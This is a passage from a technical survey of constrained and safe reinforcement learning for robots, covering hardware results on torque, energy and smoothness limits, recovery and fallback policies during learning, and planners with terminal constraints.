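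The real course had stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained each version of the policy from four random starting points (seeds) and tested each resulting policy ten times on each obstacle. One version rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed, while another made following it to within 0.2 m/s a constraint. Each cell of the table gives the share of successful attempts, then the share of time in which at least one joint exceeded the torque limit.

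| Obstacle | Tracking as reward | Tracking as constraint | Style constraints always active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% / 0.08% | 97.5% / 0.5% | 50% / 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% / 0.3% | 85% / 1.8% | 40% / 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% / 0.3% | 95% / 1.2% | 30% / 2.0% |
| Platform | 77.5% / 1.1% | 85% / 3.4% | 17.5% / 5.4% |
| Average | 79.4% / 0.5% | 90.6% / 1.7% | 34.4% / 3.7% |

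The version with tracking as a constraint had a higher success rate almost entirely because of the sideways stairs, where it succeeded in 34 of 40 attempts, against 17 for the version with tracking as a reward. On the other three obstacles combined, it succeeded in 111 of 120 attempts, against 110. Chane-Sane and colleagues report that the version with tracking as a reward often refused to climb the stairs sideways. Standing still loses that version only the reward for moving, but when tracking is a constraint, standing still also scales down all the rewards the robot could earn later. The drawback of this added pressure to move is that the version with tracking as a constraint spent about three times as long above its torque limit.

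Style constraints that stayed active everywhere cut success to 34.4 per cent and increased the time above the torque limit. A robot trained to keep its body level can't easily get its front legs onto a platform.

These are among the most useful hardware results in the field, because they cover 160 attempts per version and measure a limit directly. But cameras in the room tracked the robot's position and a stored map supplied the height of the ground around it, so the robot didn't use its own sensors to see the course. The torque figures record how long the robot exceeded the limit, but not by how much. Chane-Sane and colleagues also ran only versions of their own method on the course, so the trials don't show whether ordinary penalties would have done as well.

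The CaT paper compared methods in simulation on flat ground. CaT earned a reward of 683 and broke the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, while the paper's reproduction of N-P3O earned 593 and broke it 8 per cent of the time. Making every constraint hard prevented learning and gave a reward of zero. An earlier method that ends all future reward at any violation failed in the same way.

The likely reason is that an untrained robot almost always violates at least one constraint. If it violated each of 60 constraints independently in 5 per cent of steps, fewer than 5 per cent of its steps would be free of violations. It would almost never collect enough reward to learn that walking earns it. Soft constraints let the robot keep some of the reward while it is still clumsy.

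*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) also uses CaT, this time for Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on pointed feet. The policy transfers directly from simulation to the robot.

### An energy limit for a walking humanoid

Energy use builds up like heat in a motor, so it suits a limit on average cost. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, applied such a limit to BRUCE, a humanoid that is 70 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg. The cost at each step is the total mechanical power of its motors,

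$$c_t=\sum_j|\tau_{j,t}\,\omega_{j,t}|,$$

where $\tau_{j,t}$ is the torque of motor $j$ and $\omega_{j,t}$ its speed. For walking at 0.1 m/s, the limit is 60 J in a 24-second run, or an average of 2.5 W. A second constraint limits the difference between the robot's left and right movements. The Lagrangian method enforces both.

Huang and colleagues first tried to save energy with a penalty, testing nine weights. Low weights did little to reduce energy use, and high weights made the robot unstable, with frequent falls. They also had to search for a suitable energy limit when they used a constraint. Ordinary training produced a policy that used about 100 J, so they trained with limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 J and judged 60 J the best compromise between energy and stability. This was only four fewer settings than they tried with the penalty, though a limit in joules is easier to guess than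 a weight.

On the real robot, they compared the policy with two other controllers. One was trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, with an energy penalty. The other used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model of the robot. The table shows averages over ten 10-second runs, next to the corresponding results in the Gazebo simulator.

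| Controller | Speed, real robot | Motor power, real robot | Motor power, Gazebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0.124 m/s | 9.12 W | 9.27 W |
| PPO with penalty | 0.126 m/s | 3.91 W | 3.15 W |
| ECO | 0.122 m/s | 1.75 W | 2.37 W |

The constrained policy stayed below its limit on hardware, even though it walked a fifth faster than the commanded 0.1 m/s. On average, PPO used 2.2 times as much power as the constrained policy, and MPC used 5.2 times as much. The paper's headline ratios of 2.3 and 6 come from a graph of single runs. Huang and colleagues also selected runs in which the three controllers walked at similar speeds, because the real robot followed speed commands less accurately than the simulated one.

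This cost measures mechanical power, which doesn't capture all battery drain. A motor holding a knee bent draws current and produces heat, but it adds nothing to the cost because its speed is zero. The constrained policy walks with straighter knees and lower knee torque, which should also reduce this heat loss. Because the table omits that loss, the real saving could be larger or smaller than it suggests.

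In simulation, results got worse when Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot clearance and foot speed at contact. Runs became much shorter, and none of the three algorithms they tried met the self-collision limit. They had set the new limits at values that the policy with two constraints had already reached, so that policy should have come close to meeting all five. The failure was therefore probably due to the training rather than the limits.

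Huang and colleagues suggest that a humanoid has less room for error than a four-legged robot because it often balances on one foot. They also suspect that their critic couldn't predict self-collisions from joint angles, and that costs of very different sizes unbalanced its training. The number of constraints can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues satisfied eleven constraints on a simulated Atlas.

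In a comparison of algorithms with two constraints, P3O met both limits but took longer than the Lagrangian method. Interior-point optimisation broke the energy limit at one setting and was too conservative at another. The results in *PPO-EAL* (2026) also favour Lagrangian methods. In its training comparison for ANYmal-C, only the ordinary Lagrangian method and two versions of the paper's own refinement met the safety requirement. The study sets limits stricter than the physical ones, for example 75 N·m for a joint that can take 80 N·m, which leaves some margin for simulator errors.

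### Steadier arms on the Unitree G1

A humanoid that carries a cup or a camera needs steady arms, but its legs must still react quickly to uneven ground. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) therefore limited joint acceleration on the Unitree G1 to 600 rad/s² in the legs and waist but only 20 rad/s² in the arms. Separate limits cover torque, joint speed and how fast the commands change. To choose the values, they recorded how an existing policy moved, then set the leg limits near its normal range and the arm limits towards the lower end.

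Their method, DeCap, extends CaT with a penalty that begins before the limit. Nothing happens below 70 per cent of the limit. Between 70 and 100 per cent, the reduction in future reward is

$$\delta=p^{\max}\big(1-(1-u)^2\big),$$

where $u$ rises from 0 to 1 across that range. For an arm joint with a torque limit of 4 N·m and a $p^{\max}$ of 0.5, the penalty starts at 2.8 N·m. At 3.4 N·m, $u$ is 0.5 and the robot already loses 37.5 per cent of its future reward per step, although it is within its limit. In practice, this moves the limit inwards.

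On the real G1, Panchal and colleagues compared DeCap with CaT and with a policy whose reward includes smoothness penalties. The results are averages over three runs on the same path.

| Measurement on the robot | DeCap | CaT | Smoothness penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms: rate of change of commands (rad/s) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Arms: joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 1.75 | 3.77 | 3.82 |
| Legs: rate of change of commands (rad/s) | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
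| Legs: joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 10.72 | 11.20 | 11.37 |

The arms became much steadier and the legs changed little, as intended. Motion sensors on the head, torso and wrist also recorded less shaking with DeCap on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes. Wrist shaking was 18 to 33 per cent lower than with smoothness penalties, but head shaking was almost the same on one of the slopes. With a 1.2 kg weight on its right hand, which it had never carried in training, the robot completed every run without help under DeCap, whereas an operator had to step in to keep the comparison policy stable.

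The comparison with CaT is uneven because Panchal and colleagues gave CaT the loose leg limits for the whole body. When they kept the separate arm limits in simulation but removed the early penalty, the rate of change of the arm commands was 0.83, compared with 1.63 for CaT and 0.65 for the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came from the tighter arm limits rather than the early penalty.

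Training with smoothness penalties also worked well in simulation. The simulated robot exceeded the limits on acceleration and command changes in at most 0.31 per cent of steps, compared with 0.16 per cent for DeCap, and earned slightly more reward for following speed commands. The difference was larger on the real robot, where DeCap moved more smoothly on average. All three policies averaged far below the arm limit of 20 rad/s², but these averages don't show how often any policy exceeded a limit.

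### Soft limits in lunar gravity

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues used CaT to train a four-legged robot with an arm to walk over lunar terrain and reach for a target. No one can yet test this task on the Moon, so all their results come from simulation. They modelled a Unitree Go2 at a sixth of Earth's gravity and tested it on ground that gives way under the feet, which was not included in training. On easy terrain, the gripper stopped on average 3.2 cm from its target. In the steepest craters, the error grew to about 13 cm.

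They then trained a second policy with only the hard constraints, which forbid falling over, touching the ground with anything but the feet, and foot impacts above 150 N. The table shows the percentage of time each policy broke the soft limits over 5,000 ten-second simulated runs on easy terrain.

| Soft limit | All constraints | Hard constraints only |
|---|---|---|
| Hip and thigh torque, 23.5 N·m | 0.003 | 0.003 |
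| Knee torque, 35 N·m | 0.006 | 13.92 |
| Leg joint speed, 30 rad/s | 0 | 4.89 |
| Body speed, 0.25 m/s | 11.58 | 22.66 |
| Joint deviation from normal stance, 0.4 rad | 6.45 | 38.60 |
| Foot stumbling | 0 | 3.42 |
| Foot slip, 0.2 m/s | 2.52 | 4.27 |

The policy with all constraints violated no hard constraint in 5,000 simulated runs. The true violation rate could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000, and that bound applies only to this simulator and terrain.

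Violation rates differed greatly between the soft limits. The robot could respect its knee torque limit with almost no loss of task performance, so violations nearly vanished. The speed limit conflicted with the task. At 0.25 m/s a robot covers 2.5 m in ten seconds, and some targets were that far away. The robot also earns reward for as long as its gripper is near the target, which favours arriving early. Under CaT, the policy exceeded the speed limit more than a tenth of the time, which Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues regard as the intended behaviour of a soft constraint. A mission planner who needed 0.25 m/s to be a strict limit would have to use a different method or a longer deadline.

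The study also identifies a problem with using penalties alongside CaT. Suppose the robot earns 0.2 for its task in one step and loses 0.5 for using too much power, for a total of −0.3. A violation with $\delta=0.5$ scales this to −0.15, so breaking a constraint improves the reward for that step. The violation also halves all later reward, which may outweigh the gain, but the immediate incentive still favors the violation. High power use and torque violations tend to occur together, so the scaling tends to weaken the power penalty when it is most needed. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by rewarding low power with $e^{-P/\mu}$, where $P$ is the power and $\mu$ a scale. This term is always positive, so scaling it down always lowers the reward. The G1 policy's reward does contain penalties, including one for sliding feet, and the robot still walked well.

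### Models that turn images and instructions into actions

The policies described so far take in joint angles, speeds and sometimes the shape of the ground. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces the robot's movements. Engineers start from a large model already trained on images, text and recorded robot movements, then adjust it for the task.

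*SafeVLA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to adjust a model under safety constraints. *VLSA* (2025) agrees that such training improves safety but objects that it treats safety as a soft objective and leaves nothing to check the model's commands against a physical boundary once training ends. *VLSA* adds a separate layer that corrects commands at run time.

Two projects from 2026 keep the constraints in training but change where the safety costs come from. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model, which predicts what the camera would see after a given sequence of actions. It estimates safety costs from the predicted images and trains the VLA model to limit those costs. The robot can then learn from predicted collisions, provided the world model predicts them correctly.

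*ShieldVLA* (2026) switches between two training objectives instead of making the usual trade-off between reward and cost. It trains a critic to estimate from images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training maximises the reward while the robot can still do so, and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. A vision-language model scores the images against a written list of criteria, so no one has to label each step by hand. However, Xue and colleagues had considered such models too inaccurate to supply costs directly, and systematic errors in the scores would carry over to the critic.

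Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57 per cent compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. This suggests that SafeVLA's training had left room to improve safety without reducing performance. But these are benchmark scores relative to another method, so they don't establish how often a physical robot would hit something. A 57 per cent reduction can still leave too many collisions if the original rate was high.

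## Can a robot stay within its limits while it learns on hardware?

A simulator may leave out motor wear or uneven airflow over an air-hockey table, and engineers can correct some such errors only by training the policy on the robot itself. This is harder than training in simulation, because the robot must avoid damage before it has any data on what causes it. In reinforcement learning, the robot also has to try some actions at random to find better ones. If a robot sends 50 random commands a second and one in 100,000 would break a gearbox, the gearbox lasts 33 minutes on average.

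Engineers have to supply the missing knowledge. They can write equations for the robot and its limits, provide a cautious policy that already works, or build a controller that takes over when the robot is about to fall.

### Letting the learner choose only safe movements

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, use equations. Their method, ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold), turns any output of the policy into a command that respects the limits. It works in five steps:

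1. Write each limit as an inequality $k(s)\le0$, where $s$ is the state. To keep the tip of an arm on one side of a wall, $k$ is minus the distance to the wall.
2. Add a *slack variable* $\mu\ge0$, which measures the remaining room. The inequality becomes the equation $k(s)+\mu=0$. Half a metre from the wall, $\mu=0.5$.
3. Let the slack change at the rate $\dot\mu=\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$. Here $u_\mu$ is an artificial command, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The slack shrinks more slowly as it runs out, so it never quite reaches zero.
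4. Find the commands that keep the equation true. If the robot moves according to $\dot s=f(s)+G(s)\,u_s$, where $u_s$ is the real command, they satisfy $J_kf+J_kG\,u_s+\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu=0$. $J_k$ is the rate at which $k$ changes with the state.
5. Let the policy choose only among these commands.

The points $(s,\mu)$ that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold, and the permitted movements run along it. The full controller also corrects for drift and for errors:

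$$\begin{pmatrix}u_s\\u_\mu\end{pmatrix}=-J_u^{\dagger}J_kf\;-\;\lambda J_u^{\dagger}\big(k(s)+\mu\big)\;+\;B_u\,a.$$

- $J_u$ combines $J_kG$ and $\alpha(\mu)$, and $J_u^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest command that has the required effect.
- The first term cancels movement that would happen without any command, for example because of momentum.
- The second term is zero while the limit holds. If a disturbance pushes the robot past the limit, this term pulls it back, at a rate set by $\lambda$.
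- In the third term, $a$ is the policy's output and $B_u$ contains the permitted directions.

Suppose the policy always commands the arm to move towards the wall at 1 m/s, the arm follows speed commands exactly, and $\alpha(\mu)=10\mu$. The controller multiplies this speed by $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, so the arm moves at 0.98 m/s when it is 50 cm from the wall, 0.71 m/s at 10 cm and 0.10 m/s at 1 cm. It can still slide along the wall at full speed, because that doesn't bring it any closer to the wall. The policy can therefore explore at random without hitting the wall, and engineers can train it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. A safety filter, by contrast, corrects an unsafe command after the policy has chosen it.

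The proof assumes that engineers know every constraint and can differentiate it, and that they have an accurate model of how the robot responds to commands. It also requires that the robot never be at more limits at once than it has independent commands (seven for an arm with seven joints), and that its motors be strong enough to carry out the safe command. If the commands set accelerations instead of speeds, the constraint must take speed into account, because an arm moving too fast can't brake in time to stay within its limits.

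With an imperfect model, the robot may cross a limit, but by at most about $\eta_J\,\omega/\lambda$ if the unmodelled part of the motion is never faster than $\omega$. Here $\eta_J$ is the largest size of $J_k$. For the wall, $\eta_J=1$, so with errors of up to 0.05 m/s and $\lambda=10$ per second, the arm could go about 5 mm past the limit. An engineer could therefore place the limit 5 mm in front of the real wall.

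### A day of air hockey

Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM on a KUKA iiwa, a seven-joint arm that had to hit a puck into a goal from varying starting positions. The task had 21 constraints. Fourteen kept the joints within their ranges, five kept the mallet on the table and inside its edges, and two kept the elbow and wrist off the table. The policy first trained in simulation and then practised on the real arm for 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours. A second robot put the puck back after each shot.

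| Controller | Success rate | Average puck speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in simulation | 87% | – |
| Same policy on the real arm | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| Policy after practice on the real arm | 71% | 0.97 m/s |
| Conventional planner on the real arm | 30% | 1.23 m/s |

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a talk about the same work, Liu gives the simulated rate as 86 per cent and the same figures for the policy's other two rates. Each real-world rate comes from 100 shots, so the 71 per cent is uncertain by about 9 points either way, far less than the improvement. The planner hit the puck harder because its designers had optimised it for speed, while the learned policy's reward favoured scoring.

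The policy did so badly at first because scoring depends on the exact direction of the hit. Small errors in the simulated arm and puck barely affected the speed of a shot but ruined its aim. The critic trained in simulation also gave inaccurate value estimates for real shots. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded 100 episodes and retrained the critic on them before updating the policy. Even so, the policy scored less often after 500 episodes than it had at the start. ATACOM keeps the arm within its limits during learning, but doesn't prevent the policy from getting worse at the task.

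The largest constraint violation was close to zero in the evaluations, which consisted of 100 test shots after every 500 episodes. This result does not cover the practice shots, although ATACOM controlled the arm during those too.

Liu and colleagues tested in simulation how much the air-hockey controller depends on prior knowledge by giving it a wrong value for the arm's top speed. When the value was too low, the arm played more slowly and generally broke its constraints less often. When it was too high, the controller relied on movements that the arm couldn't make, and violations increased. With the correct value, the arm violated a constraint in 0.1 per cent of training episodes, mainly because the controller updated only 50 times a second and the arm didn't follow its commands exactly.

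In the second test, a robot had to reach a target among ten obstacles that moved as fast as it did, in fixed patterns. It arrived without a collision in 90 per cent of runs when it was given the obstacles' exact velocities. The rate fell to 64 per cent when it estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and to 34 per cent when it treated each obstacle as stationary. Even with perfect information, obstacles sometimes surrounded the robot and left it no safe command. ATACOM considers only the next movement, so it can't act early to avoid being surrounded.

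### Falling back on a cautious policy

For many robots, nobody can write an accurate model in advance. Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), learns the model during training and relies on a fallback policy while the model is poor. This policy must be safe but can be slow, and it may come from a simulator or recorded data.

SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the robot's next state. Where the robot has collected plenty of data, the networks agree, and where it has little, they tend to differ. The spread of their predictions, $\sigma_n$, therefore measures how uncertain the model is after $n$ practice runs. SOOPER adds this uncertainty to the cost:

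$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

$Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes action $a$ now and follows the fallback policy from then on. At each step, the robot carries out the learner's action only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the run and $d$ is the limit. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

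Suppose the cost limit is 10, with no discounting, and the robot has a cost of 4 so far. For the learner's proposed action, the model predicts a further cost of 3 and adds 4 for uncertainty. The total is 11, which is over the limit, so the fallback policy acts. After more practice, the uncertainty adds only 1, so the total is 8 and the learner may try the same action. The rule also lets a robot that has kept its costs low take more risk later in the run, because more of the limit remains.

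The learner trains inside the learned model. A simulated run ends when the fallback policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would earn from there. The learner therefore earns more by avoiding the switch whenever it can do better than the fallback policy. A bonus for uncertain states leads it to collect data that will improve the model.

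Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every practice run. The proof assumes that:

- random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution
- small changes in state or action cause only small changes in the next state, the reward and the cost, with known bounds
- the true dynamics belong to a known class of smooth functions, with a known bound on their complexity
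- the true dynamics always lie within the model's stated uncertainty
- the fallback policy meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start.

The second of these assumptions excludes some common cases, such as a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact or the sudden change in forces when a foot lands.

The theorem also requires a very large weight on uncertainty:

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n_s})\,\beta}{\sigma}.$$

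Here $\bar C$ is an upper bound on the cost per step, $n_s$ is the number of values that describe the state, $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence range and $\sigma$ is the size of the random disturbances. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $n_s=6$ and $\beta=2$, model uncertainty a thousandth as large as the random disturbances adds about 0.7 to the cost of every step. A robot with this weight would use its fallback policy almost all the time until its model was nearly perfect. An engineer who chooses a smaller weight gives up the guarantee and has to rely on tests.

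In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, while making 60 decisions a second. Delays in the steering and motion-capture cameras made this harder. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Wendl and colleagues repeated the training five times. The final policy earned about twice the reward of the fallback policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is good evidence for one car on one track, but five training runs are too few to estimate how often the method fails.

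### Testing a policy on many possible robots

Vignola and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties often make a robot too cautious, and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their method, sampling-based safe reinforcement learning (SBSRL), draws a set of models that all fit the data and requires the policy to stay within its limit in every one. If a car avoids the tyres in four sampled models but hits one in the fifth, the policy fails. More data makes the models more alike, so more policies can meet this requirement.

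SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. Each run must pass through states where the model is uncertain enough to learn something. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this constraint, the robot uses it without extra exploration.

The guarantee depends on at least one sampled model being close to the real robot. Vignola and colleagues calculate how many samples make this likely, and the number grows extremely fast. For a state with six values and a moderate prior error ($B=1$ in their formula), 95 per cent confidence takes about 24,000 models if a random error function has a 37 per cent chance of staying within the required accuracy for any one value. If the chance is 5 per cent, it takes about 4 billion. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, and that the method also learned safely on a real robot. As with SOOPER, the practical version uses a small set of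 neural networks, so the evidence for its safety comes more from experiments than from the theorem.

### Recovery policies

A recovery policy is a fallback that only has to bring the robot back from danger. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train one alongside a task policy that only maximizes reward. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability that each proposed action will lead to a constraint violation. If this estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

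The critic needs examples of violations to learn about them, so Thananjeyan and colleagues first train it on recorded examples, which people can collect under supervision. In a maze, for instance, the recordings would include a few deliberate collisions with walls. The examples don't have to show how to do the task.

Discounting determines how early the recovery policy takes over. With a discount factor of 0.8, a certain collision ten steps ahead has a discounted risk of only 0.11. A threshold of 0.2 would trigger recovery seven steps before the collision, which may be too late for a heavy robot.

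Thananjeyan and colleagues used camera images to train the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for research, to avoid obstacles. Their method, Recovery RL, traded off successes against constraint violations three times more efficiently than the next best method. This measure is only relative, and the robot still violated its constraints during training.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, object that such a critic may be inaccurate for the current learner because its training data came from a different policy. In their experiments at Google, they used an explicit rule to trigger recovery on a four-legged robot when its body was too low or tilted too far, before it fell.

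If the learner regains control as soon as the robot leaves this danger zone, it may steer straight back in, which can cause rapid switching between the two policies. Yang and colleagues therefore use a simplified model of the robot's body to predict the next few steps under the learner's control. The recovery policy keeps control until every predicted step is outside the danger zone. The learner also receives a penalty of 1 each time the recovery policy is used, so it learns to need less help.

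Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, describes the results on the robot:

| Task | Falls | Share of time under recovery control | What the robot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient walking | 0 | 20% → near 0% | To use 34% less energy |
| Catwalk, with feet close together | 0 | Decreased | To place its feet 40.9% closer together |
| Balancing on two legs | 4 | 82.5% → 67.5% | To jump up to four times instead of once |

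Yang and colleagues count fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of hardware time. The third task had four falls, but that result is less impressive than it seems because the recovery policy still controlled the robot two thirds of the time at the end, and the learner had first trained in simulation. It learned the other two skills from scratch on the robot.

Before learning began, engineers used the real robot to find out what causes a fall, adjusting the boundary of the danger zone while a random policy controlled the robot. In all three tasks, a conventional controller calculated the motor torques, and the learner chose only the rhythm of the steps and where to place the feet. This left fewer ways to fall than if the learner had controlled the motors directly.

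### When rescues distort learning

When the learner proposes a dangerous action, a recovery policy replaces it with a safe one. If the training data pair the safe action with the good outcome, the learner never learns that its own proposal triggered the recovery policy. Thananjeyan et al. and Yang et al. therefore record the action the learner proposed instead of the one the robot carried out.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fix doesn't suit every algorithm. It works for methods that learn the value of each proposed action, such as the one in Recovery RL. But PPO makes an action more or less likely based on what followed it. This assumes that the learner's own actions produced the outcome, which isn't true during a rescue.

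The usual correction, importance sampling, reweights each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. Many recovery controllers always choose the same action in a given state, so they have no probability density to put in that ratio. SafeExplorer instead leaves the recovery steps out of the sum:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbf{1}[s_t\in\mathcal{R}]\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\,r(\tau)\Big].$$

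Here $\theta$ contains the learner's network weights, $\mathcal{R}$ is the region where the learner has control, and $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of the run. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 inside $\mathcal{R}$ and 0 outside it. If the recovery policy controls ten steps of a 100-step run, the update adjusts only the learner's choices in the other 90, but uses the reward from all 100. A choice that led to a rescue that reduced the total reward therefore becomes less likely.

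The formula is exact because the probability of a run is a product of the probabilities of the physics, the learner's choices and the recovery policy's choices. Only the learner's choices depend on $\theta$, so the other factors disappear from the derivative. The formula improves the combined performance of the learner and the recovery policy, and Daneshmand and colleagues assume that the recovery policy stays active after training. An engineer who removed it would be left with a learner that was not optimised to work alone.

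SafeExplorer also enlarges the learner's region as training proceeds and teaches the learner to imitate recovery actions, but only from successful rescues. In simulation, it had 255 times fewer training falls than ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on the four-legged Ant and 21 times fewer on a model of the Unitree Go1. Its final reward was at least as high. These ratios mostly reflect the benefit of a recovery controller, which ordinary PPO lacked, and they exclude any falls that occurred while developing that controller.

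The Ant results are better evidence for the corrected formula. In the Ant tests, 8.7 per cent of rescues ended in a fall. SafeExplorer reached the required reward in all ten training runs, while a version that treated recovery steps as the learner's own did so in two. Daneshmand and colleagues ran no hardware tests, and they say training from scratch on a real robot would still need too much data.

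### What each method must know first

In his talk, Liu sorts methods by whether engineers know the constraints and the dynamics in advance, and says safe exploration is possible mainly when they know both. The methods above broadly fit that pattern, since those with the strongest safety guarantees also have the most demanding requirements.

| Method | Knowledge needed before learning | What it promises during learning |
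|---|---|---|
| ATACOM | Equations for all constraints and for the robot's motion | Limits hold at every step, or nearly so if the model error is small |
| SOOPER | A fallback policy that is safe under every plausible model, and a bound on model error | Expected cost stays within the limit, with high probability |
| SBSRL | A rough model with a known error bound, under which some policy is safe | Expected cost stays within the limit, with high probability |
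| Recovery RL | Recorded examples of violations | Fewer violations, with no firm bound |
| Google's legged robot | A danger zone, a recovery policy and a simplified model | Few falls, with no firm bound |
| SafeExplorer | A region for the learner and a recovery controller | Few falls if the controller works, with no firm bound |

ATACOM suits an arm bolted to a table, because engineers can take the limits from drawings and the motion from the arm's specifications. An equation for whether a legged robot can still avoid falling is much harder to write, so a recovery policy is more practical there. But engineers often train recovery and fallback policies in simulation, so the sim-to-real gap also affects the policies meant to keep the robot safe. The constraints in the air-hockey, race-car and walking trials protected the robots, a table and three tyres rather than people. For a robot that learns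 near people, engineers would also need to predict how those people move, and in the obstacle test, ATACOM's success rate fell sharply when predictions of motion were poor.

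## How does a planner keep a robot's path within constraints?

Unlike ATACOM, which considers only the next movement, a planner predicts where a whole sequence of commands would take the robot and rejects any sequence that breaks a limit. In model predictive control (MPC), the robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first command, and plans again from wherever it has ended up. At each step it solves

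$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\ \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(s_i,a_i)+\ell_N(s_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad s_0=s_{\text{now}},\qquad s_{i+1}=f(s_i,a_i),\qquad c_j(s_i,a_i)\le d_j,\qquad s_N\in\mathcal{T}.$$

- $N$ is the number of steps in the plan, called the horizon.
- $\ell$ measures how badly the robot does its task at each step, and $\ell_N$ does the same for the final state. Control engineers call these costs, but they express the task, so they correspond to a negative reward.
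- $f$ is the model, which predicts the next state from the current state and command.
- $c_j\le d_j$ is the $j$-th constraint, which must hold at every step of the plan.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of states in which a plan may end.

Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, solve a problem of this kind 200 times a second for a simulated Unitree Z1 arm. Their $\ell$ penalises the squared distance between the gripper and its target. It also adds a small penalty for large joint accelerations, which are the planner's commands. The arm's equations of motion give the torque that each acceleration requires, so the planner can rule out excessive torque before the arm moves.

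### Why the end of the plan matters

Suppose a robot travels towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs $2^2/(2\times2)=1.0$ m to stop. Its planner looks 0.5 s ahead in steps of 0.1 s, favours speed, and puts no constraint on the final state.

When the wall is 1.0 m away, five steps at full speed bring the robot to the wall but not past it, so this plan meets every constraint. After the robot carries out the first step, the wall is 0.8 m away and the robot can no longer stop in time. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at 0.9 m/s. The planner still finds a solution, because full braking would move the robot only 0.75 m within the 0.5 s horizon. One step later, even full braking would take the robot past the wall within the horizon, so the problem has no solution.

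Requiring every plan to end at rest prevents this. The full-speed plan ends at 2 m/s, so the planner rejects it. Once the robot has one plan that ends at rest, it will always have another, because after the first step it can keep the rest of the old plan and add a step of standing still. This property, that a solution now guarantees a solution at the next step, is called *recursive feasibility*. The argument assumes that the model is exact and that the wall doesn't move.

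The drawback is that the robot becomes slow. After its first command, only 0.4 s of the plan remains, in which it can slow down by at most 0.8 m/s. If it starts from rest, it therefore never exceeds 0.8 m/s, even in an empty hall. To travel at 2 m/s, it would need to plan 1.1 s ahead, and longer plans take longer to compute.

A plan can also end while the robot is moving, provided there is still room to stop. At speed $v$ this robot needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop, so $\mathcal{T}$ can contain every state at least that far from the wall. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 1.0 m from the wall, full braking for 0.5 s slows it to 1 m/s and leaves it 0.25 m from the wall, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop. The robot can therefore travel at 2 m/s with the same short horizon and brake at the last moment.

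For recursive feasibility, $\mathcal{T}$ must be *control invariant*, which means that from every state in it, some permitted command must lead to another state in it. Lunardi and colleagues point out that a subset of the safe set isn't necessarily control invariant. For example, one subset contains the states where the robot has enough room to stop and is moving at 1 m/s or faster. The robot is safe in all of these states, but near the wall it can stay safe only by slowing below 1 m/s, which takes it out of the subset. An engineer who shrinks an approximate safe set as a precaution may therefore lose the guarantee of recursive feasibility.

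### A learned safe set for a robot arm

No simple formula like $v^2/4$ exists for an arm with several joints. Lunardi and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate, for each posture and direction of movement, the highest speed from which the arm can still stop without hitting anything. They used 600,000 training examples, which took about ten hours to compute on a 32-core machine. A safety margin then reduces the network's estimate, for example by 30 per cent.

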